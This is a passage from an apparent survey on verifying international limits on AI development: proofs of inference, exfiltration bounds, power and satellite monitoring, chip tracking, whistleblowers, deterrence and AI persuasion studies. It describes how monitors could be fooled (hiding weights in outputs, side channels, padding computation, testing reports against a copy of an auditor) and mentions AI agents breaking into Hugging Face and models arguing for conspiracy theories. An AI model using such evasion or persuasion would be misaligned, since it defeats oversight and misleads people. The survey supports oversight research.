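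### Proofs in place of a sealed facility

Guarding a sealed facility in every data centre would be difficult, since even a few leaked bits could matter. Cankaya's fallback is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could prove to a verifier that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights.

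These proofs take a lot of computing power, but random sampling keeps the total down. Cankaya starts from an existing system that needs 803 seconds on one graphics chip (GPU) to prove one computation by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If there were no failures that day, one could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 GPUs.

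In November 2026, Anthropic and academic and industry partners released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, which they tested on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Making the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to a company's computing costs.

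FlashProve is also one of the few documented cases of AI doing work in this field. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Claude helped to optimise the verification software. The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the underlying protocol is secure. Claude improved software within a project that people designed, which is far less than building a verification system by itself.

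The proofs also have gaps. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. FlashProve also uses a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Ticong notes that when researchers compared 192 replies from the usual version with the whole-number model's top choices, none matched throughout, so a company could not simply add the proofs to the service it already runs.

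### Work that leaves no record

A prover might run a secret computation on monitored servers and smuggle out the result. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to limit how much information could escape like this. All traffic from the cluster passes through a device controlled by the verifier, which records hashes of the encrypted data. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. More accurate predictions leave less room for hidden information in the outputs.

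If the permitted computation gives an output token a probability p, the token can carry −log₂ p bits that the computation does not explain. This is 1 bit if p is 50%, but only about 0.0145 bits if p is 99%. Suppose a cluster sends out a billion tokens a day, and its owner has secretly trained a model with 100 billion parameters, or 1.6 trillion bits. Smuggling out the weights would take more than four years at 1 bit per token, and about 300 years at 0.0145 bits. But even the lower rate would let through 1.8 megabytes a day, enough text for several long research reports. The method would therefore do much more to keep a secret model from leaving the cluster than to keep a secret discovery from leaving.

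This proposal is a design with a plan for a prototype. Companies could use a similar method for their own security. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes an isolated server that regenerates a random sample of a company's logged answers with a trusted copy of the model. If the new answers differ too much from the logged ones, the security team investigates whether someone is hiding stolen weights in the logged answers.

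A prover could also bypass the monitored cables by sending data through radio signals or the power supply. Cankaya recommends using filters and jamming to keep such channels below a kilobit per second, which is much easier than blocking them completely. A channel at that limit could still carry about 11 megabytes a day.

Memory wiping can expose data hidden on the servers themselves. The verifier fills all of a server's memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then asks for pieces of it without warning. If the server returns every piece correctly and quickly, it has no room left for a hidden model. Speed matters because the prover might keep some of the random data on another machine. A server can read its own memory in about 100 billionths of a second, but fetching data from another server takes 10 to 20 times as long. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network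 can use this difference to tell one server's memory from another's. Wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their drives would take hours.

Sensors offer a separate check on the total amount of work. Suppose the declared work should use between 95 and 105 megawatts, and the meter reads 105. The declared work might be using only 95, leaving the owner 10 megawatts, enough for thousands of chips, for something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power reading allows, and examines how extra information would help the verifier. Power readings reveal a good deal about a computer when its owner is not trying to deceive anyone, but it is not yet clear how well they work when the owner is.

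Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Claude examined records of power, temperature, memory use and chip activity. Claude judged whether the chips were training a model or running one, estimated the model's size, and cited the signals it had relied on. Cankaya lists how well such AI inspectors can resist deception as an open problem. For example, an operator might add pointless calculations to make training look like ordinary use.

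Better AI analysis also makes the prover's secrets harder to protect. War on the Rocks warns that it makes it easier both to detect violations and to infer other things from the same data. An AI system that can recognise secret training from a power reading may also be able to work out the size of a rival's newest model. The prover may then insist on less detailed readings, which would make cheating easier.

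### Location checks, licences and meters on the chip

Other controls would sit inside the AI chips. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a request and times its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to a company in Germany has not moved to another continent. But the check only locates the secret key that signs the reply, so an owner who extracted the key could leave it in Germany and move the chip.

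A licensing system would make a chip stop or slow down unless its owner regularly obtained a signed permit. A regulator could issue 30-day permits and refuse to renew them for chips that inspectors could no longer find. A meter would count the calculations a chip performs. Combined with licensing, it could let a company buy permission for a fixed amount of computation. These mechanisms would not show whether a chip is training a dangerous model or answering routine questions, so regulators would also need other checks.

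Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the stronger monitoring in Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections, as makers and sellers of controlled medicines do in the United States. Eventually, software on the chips would let either country halt them at any time. The essay's guess is that this would raise chip prices by a few per cent.

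A halt switch would let each country respond immediately to cheating, but it could also be used as a weapon. In a crisis, one government could shut down data centres that the other country's hospitals and banks depend on, and a hacker who gained control of the switch could do the same. Baker and colleagues suggest that such enforcement tools should require approval from several parties. That would prevent one side from abusing the switch, but a state that cheated could then veto its own punishment.

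On-chip controls could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, according to Baker and colleagues, but they pose severe security problems, and states might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. It is hard to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Inspectors could scan the chip's circuits and use software to compare billions of tiny components with the design. AI systems might help to write this software and find suspicious differences, though this is only a hope for now. The scan might also miss a back door in the chemistry of the silicon.

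### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a pause of about ten years that would rely on a different kind of chip. Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are not practical for training new ones.

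To answer a question, a process called inference, a chip reads a model's weights and calculates the reply. Training also requires the chip to repeatedly work out how each weight should change and then change it. An inference-only chip would restrict operations that training needs. Its makers could also set it to run only models that have passed safety tests. People could keep using AI systems during a pause in AI development, but those systems could not use the new chips to train more capable successors.

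The proposal relies on the fact that only a few companies can make advanced chips. ASML's chip-printing machines, for example, depend on mirrors from a single German company. If the governments that host these suppliers agreed, they could decide which chips factories produce. Fithian says that China has come closest to building its own supply chain but still depends on parts from abroad.

Existing chips would be a bigger problem, since data centres already hold many that can train models. States would have to register most of these and verify that nobody was using them for training. Fithian thinks this is feasible because expensive equipment leaves sales and tax records, and because a frontier training run needs so many chips. The plan would still need taps, sensors and random checks, at least in its early years, but these would become less important as old chips wore out.

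AI systems could look for ways to train models on a proposed inference-only chip before factories made millions of them. This would be valuable because flaws in finished hardware are hard to fix. But a better training algorithm, which AI systems could help to discover, might later get round a restriction that had seemed secure. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. The researchers study a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is doing so.

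### Verified disclosures of how companies use compute

A less drastic proposal would leave the chips as they are. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants frontier AI companies to report regularly how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland thinks publishing the figures is desirable but less important than verifying them.

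Lifland thinks nearly all plans for pacing would need such a system, unless they switched the chips off. For example, a rule might require a company to wait three months before its own staff can use a new model. An auditor who watched only the company's main research computers would miss staff using the model on a cluster the auditor didn't know about. To rule this out, the auditor would need to know how much compute the company has and what all of it is doing. The same applies to a rule that a company must monitor its AI agents, because the company could switch off the monitoring on hidden machines.

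Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, for example 10% of the total. Delaying only training runs would leave researchers free to keep improving algorithms. If algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, a run that starts a year late will get about 2.8 times as much out of the same chips. Lifland calls this unused progress a "software overhang". It could cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumes, or a rival could steal the new algorithms.

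The reports would be hard to verify because the categories overlap. A company that reports using 9% of its compute for AI research and 70% for customers might be using some of the "customer" compute to help its own researchers. It might also send research tasks to another company's model. Safety research is also hard to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at research.

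AI systems might be able to classify millions of computing jobs a day, which no human team could do. Cankaya points to Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to analyse how customers use Claude. Clio has detected coordinated misuse, and Anthropic's staff see only high-level summaries of the conversations. Anthropic deliberately keeps Clio's findings separate from automatic enforcement. Clio shows that AI systems can sort large amounts of AI use by purpose when the company running them wants accurate results. A company trying to stay under a cap, however, would have a reason to disguise research as customer service.

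Lifland says he has medium confidence in the overall argument. Disclosures within one country could be easier to arrange than checks between rival states, because companies might show a domestic auditor records that they would never show a foreign government. Domestic disclosures would also let engineers test the methods before a treaty depended on them.

### Readiness of the technology

Companies have started to test parts of this technology in combination. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is also working on memory wiping and power analysis. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers decides how to test the equipment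 and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement is closer to treaty conditions than a demonstration by the equipment's designers would be, but a research cluster is far smaller than a frontier data centre and easier to guard.

By one rough estimate from 2026, fewer than 100 people work full-time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, which is very few for the size of the task. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, likewise describes the builders as a small group of engineers. According to *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the development of demonstrations is in its infancy because of shortages of talent, funding and coordination. With so few people, AI labour could make a large difference by writing code, running tests and searching for flaws. It could help less with the shortage of test sites or governments' reluctance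 to let foreign equipment into their data centres.

Governments would also have to agree on what to measure. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the two countries could turn general goals into claims that inspectors can check. They distinguish approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and treat them as complementary. They consider some mechanisms more mature than others, and call for more research and testing and for talks with officials and companies. It also matters that both countries trust the research, since a state may reject a device that only its rival's engineers have tested.

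None of the technical systems is ready to enforce a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once verification technology worked. Until then, states that want to stop dangerous training may also have to give up much of the harmless computing that their economies depend on.

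## Finding hidden projects and enforcing the rules

Inspectors can put taps and meters only in data centres they know about, and a state that wanted to break an agreement could build another one in secret. The convention that banned biological weapons had no effective means of verification, and, as Carlsmith notes, the Soviet Union ran a huge research programme across many facilities for years despite the ban.

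In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the control of AI hardware into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a violation. Governments can cut the power to a known site if monitoring breaks down there, and they can halt a chip factory they are unable to track, but they have no similar fallback if the search fails. The search does get easier with time, because governments that track all new chips need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement begins.

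### Satellite images and electricity records

Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute's researchers recognise AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. If they can't find a site in published images, they use AI tools to search building permits and other documents, which often give a more precise address. This is one of the few steps in the search for data centres where people already rely on AI.

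Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100 equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip:

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
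| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | 43% of American commercial buildings have something similar |

The best measured result on detection fits this pattern. It comes from Joshua Clymer's test of a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They warn that the 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis and applies to owners who are not trying to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads for every million it checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is running AI or something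 else.

Whether a 10 MW limit is good enough depends on what the agreement bans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine set the ceiling at 10²⁷. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a secret project achieved 40% of that, it would reach the two limits after roughly these times:

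| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

Much of the enforcement of the higher limit could therefore rely on satellites. A site too small for Clymer's program to recognise could exceed the lower limit in a month. The lower limit also accounts for improvements in algorithms, which will make a run of 10²⁴ operations more dangerous every year.

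Electricity records could also help to find hidden data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. An AI system could look for this pattern among millions of customers and compare each match with the business the customer claims to run. But cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and the United States alone has 137 large ones. A 100-chip site uses no more power than many ordinary businesses. The electricity company would also have to cooperate, and a government hiding its own project could order it to refuse or to falsify the records.

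Nuclear inspectors have long used some of these methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections. This is a precedent for the method, but not evidence of how well AI systems would perform it.

A determined state would try to hide even a large site. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could put 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They found that power and cooling were manageable but maintenance was a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption every half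 hour, and technicians could not easily reach it.

Once the underwater site was running, infrared cameras would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water, and underwater microphones would do only slightly better. Its construction would be much easier to spot. The project would need pressure vessels that few shipyards can build, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, so an AI system could watch for a cable ship that lingers where nobody has announced a cable. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely hiding places. According to Scher and Thiergart, intelligence agencies could look for data centres using the methods they already have for detecting underground construction.

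### Following the chips

Investigators can start by tracing chips instead of looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the data centres that house only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. Much of the remaining 4.5 million probably belongs to owners whom investigators could also identify. That would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took a little over a tenth of that number.

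Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal who is using it. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, warns that AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, sometimes under secret arrangements. It also notes that many sites below 100 MW could together provide a lot of compute. A developer could spread a training run across several of these sites, and Baker and colleagues see the growing success of such decentralised training as a challenge for every method of finding hidden clusters.

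AI systems could help by reading more records than customs officers and financial investigators have time to read. Suppose a hotel group in a country with few data centres imports 3,000 AI chips. An AI system might discover that the group shares an address with four other importers, that one of them has bought industrial chillers, and that everything was paid for from the same bank account. Each fact appears in a different database, perhaps in a different language. Baker and colleagues also suggest consulting suppliers of data-centre equipment, because a large site needs many specialised components besides chips. They would also look for implausible explanations, such as an AI company's claim that it used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

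This kind of search is still only a proposal, and smugglers would adapt to it, for instance by splitting an order among 50 buyers. The search would be easier if governments recorded each chip from the factory onwards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register with a documented chain of custody. Investigators would then look for gaps in one set of records instead of reconstructing years of sales.

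### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Chips are of less use for finding a small research team. The 28 methods that Scher lists for verifying a research ban fall into four groups:

| What the mechanisms target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
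| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checks on training methods and on what people ask AI models to do |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Protecting algorithms, data and models that can do AI research |

Scher prefers automated methods for declared organisations, but for covert projects he most trusts whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, which depend mainly on people. AI labour therefore seems more useful once inspectors know where to look.

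An AI system could narrow the search for hidden projects by following the publications and job changes of the people able to push frontier AI forward, who by Scher's estimate number in the thousands or tens of thousands. If 15 specialists in the same training technique stopped publishing within a few months and moved to the same city, an intelligence agency would want to know why. The IAEA already collects and analyses scientific literature for a similar purpose. But people also stop publishing because they join a company that keeps its research private, have children or lose interest, so a pattern like this could justify little more than a few questions.

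Rewards could persuade insiders to come forward. Scher's model is the American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. International inspectors could follow up a tip with a search at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such inspections anywhere in another member state, though no member has ever used this right.

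### Research on eight chips

Some research would probably escape all of these methods because it needs too few chips to detect reliably. By Barnett's estimate, mentioned earlier, about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. That is about 10²¹ operations in total, which eight H100s could perform in under four days at the 40% efficiency assumed above.

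The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owning eight would be legal, but using them for prohibited research would be a crime.

A ban on research would still have some value. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. Most researchers and investors would also obey the law. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. However, researchers in a hostile government's secret laboratory would have no reason to fear prosecution at home.

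### When AI systems do the research

Automated research makes covert projects harder to find because AI systems are easy to copy and hide, especially models small enough to run on consumer hardware. It also removes potential witnesses. Suppose everyone who knows about a secret project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 people involved, the chance that at least one of them does so is

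1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98%

With five people, it is under 10%. So a project that replaced most of its scientists with AI systems would greatly weaken one of the methods Scher considers best for finding it.

On the other hand, people have fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring researchers. A government would violate a scientist's privacy by reading every message she sent, but it could record everything an AI research agent wrote with much less controversy, at least if the agent's work did not contain anyone's personal data. In a monitored data centre, inspectors could examine the whole research process, including ideas that a human scientist would never have written down.

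Which effect matters more depends on how many chips remain hidden. Scher calls secret data centres the hardest challenge, because a developer that already has AI systems that can do the research needs only compute to continue. He therefore suggests preventing the development of such systems, or at least their spread. This would be far easier before a rival had stolen a copy.

### Automated compliance at home

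A government that can detect violations of its rules still has to enforce them. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within a country, since a serious effort to enforce a law usually deters most people from breaking it. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the options to tax collection, in which employers withhold income tax before paying wages and the tax office later pursues anyone who has underpaid. For AI, a regulator could check chip buyers' identities and issue licences in advance, then fine violators or seize their chips.

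AI systems could do much of the routine work for both companies and regulators, which is known as automated compliance. If a law required companies to report every training run above a certain size, a company's AI system could prepare the report from the company's computing logs. The regulator's system could compare the report with the company's chip purchases and electricity bills, and flag a data centre that ran at full power in a month with no reported training. Automation could also make compliance cheaper, which would weaken the objection that safety rules are too expensive for small companies.

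The same approach could speed up approvals. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans before starting and that an automated system screen them, which would take much less time than existing reviews of medical trials. He expects registration to prevent mainly accidental violations, because a company planning a deliberate one would not register it. But a company caught doing unregistered work would find it harder to claim that it had misunderstood the rules.

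These systems exist only as designs. A company could also test its reports on a copy of the regulator's AI system before submitting them, as a developer might with an AI auditor, so the regulator would need people to investigate a random sample of approved reports in full. People should also decide penalties, since a company accused of a crime on the basis of a model's output cannot easily cross-examine the model.

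### Export controls and sanctions

A government cannot fine a developer in another country, but it can make chips harder for that developer to get. It could do this through the makers of the most advanced chips, the makers of the machines that print them, or the only three suppliers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that governments refuse by default any transfer of chips or chip-making equipment outside the monitored system. AI systems could help licensing officers check whether a buyer is what it claims to be. But export controls don't affect chips the developer already has, and better algorithms will let it do more with them.

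Countries that stay outside an agreement are another problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, they think the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They propose attracting other states with security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions on those that refuse. They believe the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other country.

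AI systems might help governments estimate whom a sanction would hurt and how the target would evade it, but agreeing to act is harder. A government that has found a hidden data centre through secret sources may be unwilling to show its evidence, and other states may not want to lose trade over an accusation they cannot check. A case built from satellite images and shipping records is easier to share. If an AI system found the evidence in those images and records, each government could use its own system to check them.

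### Sabotage and military force

If a state expelled its inspectors and resumed dangerous training, sanctions might take years to have any effect. Carlsmith thinks the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes may then be needed as a fallback. States could even agree to build their approved data centres in places vulnerable to attack, so each would know the other could respond if the agreement collapsed.

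Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2025 that such threats might restrain AI development without a treaty. A country has good reason to fear a rival that is close to superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate the world or might lose control of it. The country would therefore be tempted to sabotage the rival's project. If every country expects this, none gains much from a reckless attempt at superintelligence, and each has a reason to limit its own projects enough to avoid provoking sabotage. This idea is called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because they would be destroyed in return.

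Carlsmith's reply is that such a regime looks "dangerously unstable". It works only while countries cannot defend themselves well against sabotage. The earlier example of two racing countries shows how much could depend on this. In the version with a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 0.60 to your country and mutual restraint 0.54. Suppose an attempt that the rival sabotages is worth only 0.30, because of the lost time and the conflict that follows. If s is the chance of successful sabotage, restraint is the better choice when

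0.60(1 − s) + 0.30s < 0.54

which means that s must be above 20%. If better defences reduced the chance from 25% to 15%, your country would go from holding back to racing, perhaps without its rival noticing that anything had changed.

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith proposes that AI systems help secure the world's computers against rogue AI, but notes that better security might also undermine deterrence based on cyberattacks. A country that could no longer rely on cyberattacks might turn to military force instead. Deterrence also depends on finding the rival's project. A state with a well-hidden data centre has less to fear, and a false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless data centre.

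Carlsmith does grant that the idea has one serious advantage, since it could emerge from the existing rivalry between states without negotiation. Data centres have already become part of armed conflict. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted a facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. That claim suggests that threats against data centres are credible, although it had nothing to do with restraining AI development.

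Carlsmith is most wary of using AI labour for military enforcement. In a footnote, he calls it "one of the scariest applications" and says that it deserves special caution. An AI system that misreads a customs form might delay a shipment, but a government that launched an attack because of an AI system's mistaken warning could start a war between nuclear powers. The leaders involved might have too little time to check the evidence.

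### Who controls the enforcers

An organisation that can find and stop AI projects anywhere would have a great deal of power, which it could misuse. Scher warns that governments could use some of the mechanisms he describes for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Carlsmith thinks that the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithmic research would quickly become "extremely scary in itself", even if AI systems helped to protect privacy. To find every group of eight chips, investigators would need access to offices, universities and private homes.

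AI labour makes this danger worse. A government that wants to watch its citizens has always needed many people to read their letters and listen to their calls. Those people are expensive, and some refuse orders or talk to journalists. AI systems could do the same work cheaply and without objecting.

One way to limit intrusion is to keep the scope of monitoring narrow. Monitoring only large data centres and a few thousand chip buyers does not require reading anyone's private messages. Scher points out that whistleblower programmes also intrude very little. However, a narrow scope leaves more violations undetected, particularly in small-scale research. Carlsmith suggests that states could allow for this by lowering the limits on compute as algorithms improve.

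Shared control is another safeguard. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting dates on which powers expire unless governments renew them. Scher proposes that searches be approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. Within a country, the regulator can also be separate from the companies that build AI, just as the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft but doesn't make them. Carlsmith doubts that this separation would survive between states, because there is no neutral party to regulate them. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of the governing council. Each could restrain the other, but smaller countries would have little protection if the two acted together.

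A privacy-preserving design, such as an AI auditor that reports only a verdict, would limit what enforcers learn. But it protects people only as long as the auditor keeps answering the same question. A government that could secretly change the question from "does this code contain a new training method?" to "does this author criticise the government?" could use the same system just as effectively to find its critics. The signed plans proposed for AI auditors could guard against this, but only if any change required the agreement of the people under review or someone they trust.

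Carlsmith points out that unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power, in whichever company or government gets furthest ahead. Restraint might give other institutions time to prepare for that. He is still most worried about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI to achieve military dominance and then imposes restraint on everyone else. Such a coalition would have less need to share its methods with rivals or win their consent, and so less reason to accept any of these safeguards.

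## Using AI to inform or persuade people about AI risk

In a democracy, most kinds of restraint on AI development need public support, though a coalition that imposes restraint by force needs little. A legislature is unlikely to cap training runs if voters see no danger in them, and investors may punish a company that delays development. Changing such attitudes is the last of the four roles Carlsmith proposes for AI labour. He also expects AI systems to improve public reasoning in general, which would help people judge AI risk.

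For example, a woman who reads that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face may wonder whether they could break into her bank. An AI system can answer her question, which a newspaper article can't, and can answer a million other people the same evening. A legislator's aide with two days before a hearing could have an AI system condense 40 technical reports into five pages, with a link to the passage behind each claim.

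### Informing and persuading

An AI system informs people if it helps them judge a question for themselves, and persuades them if it tries to move them towards a view that somebody chose beforehand. If a user asked whether governments should cap training runs, an informing system would give her the best evidence for and against a cap, while a persuading system would give only the facts most likely to win her over. Both answers might be entirely true, and both might change her mind, but the persuading system would have answered differently if its operator had wanted the opposite result.

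*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether an AI system's influence is legitimate. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. The researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss proposals from four earlier deliberative polls with one of six AI models, which were not instructed to persuade. Half of the 12 topics concerned AI chatbots, including how human-like they should be.

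About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, while a control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern. Unlike the deliberative polls, the AI conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, perhaps because people in a private chat never have to listen to an opponent. The results are mildly reassuring about models that merely discuss a question, although, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, two processes can shift opinion similarly for very different reasons.

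### AI systems against expert persuaders

AI systems that try to persuade are better at it than people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

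The human persuaders included semi-finalists and champions of major international debating competitions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000:

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
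| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but the tool did not significantly improve their results.

The AI systems' lead seems to come from how much information they supply. They wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human message length and speed, their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and they did no better than the coached debaters.

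The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI system increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither group had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A treaty can take years to negotiate, so a campaign would have to keep talking to the same people,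 and nobody has yet shown that the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few people would spend 14 minutes discussing compute limits with a campaign's chatbot unpaid.

### What happens to accuracy

Participants in these experiments could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

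An earlier line of research had encouraged hopes that AI persuasion would favour the truth. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that short conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still there two months later. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, replicated the immediate effect but also tested the reverse. Each participant named a conspiracy theory that he or she was unsure about, and the researchers told the model to argue either for it or against it. Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

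| Version of GPT-4o | Increase when the model argued for the theory | Decrease when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

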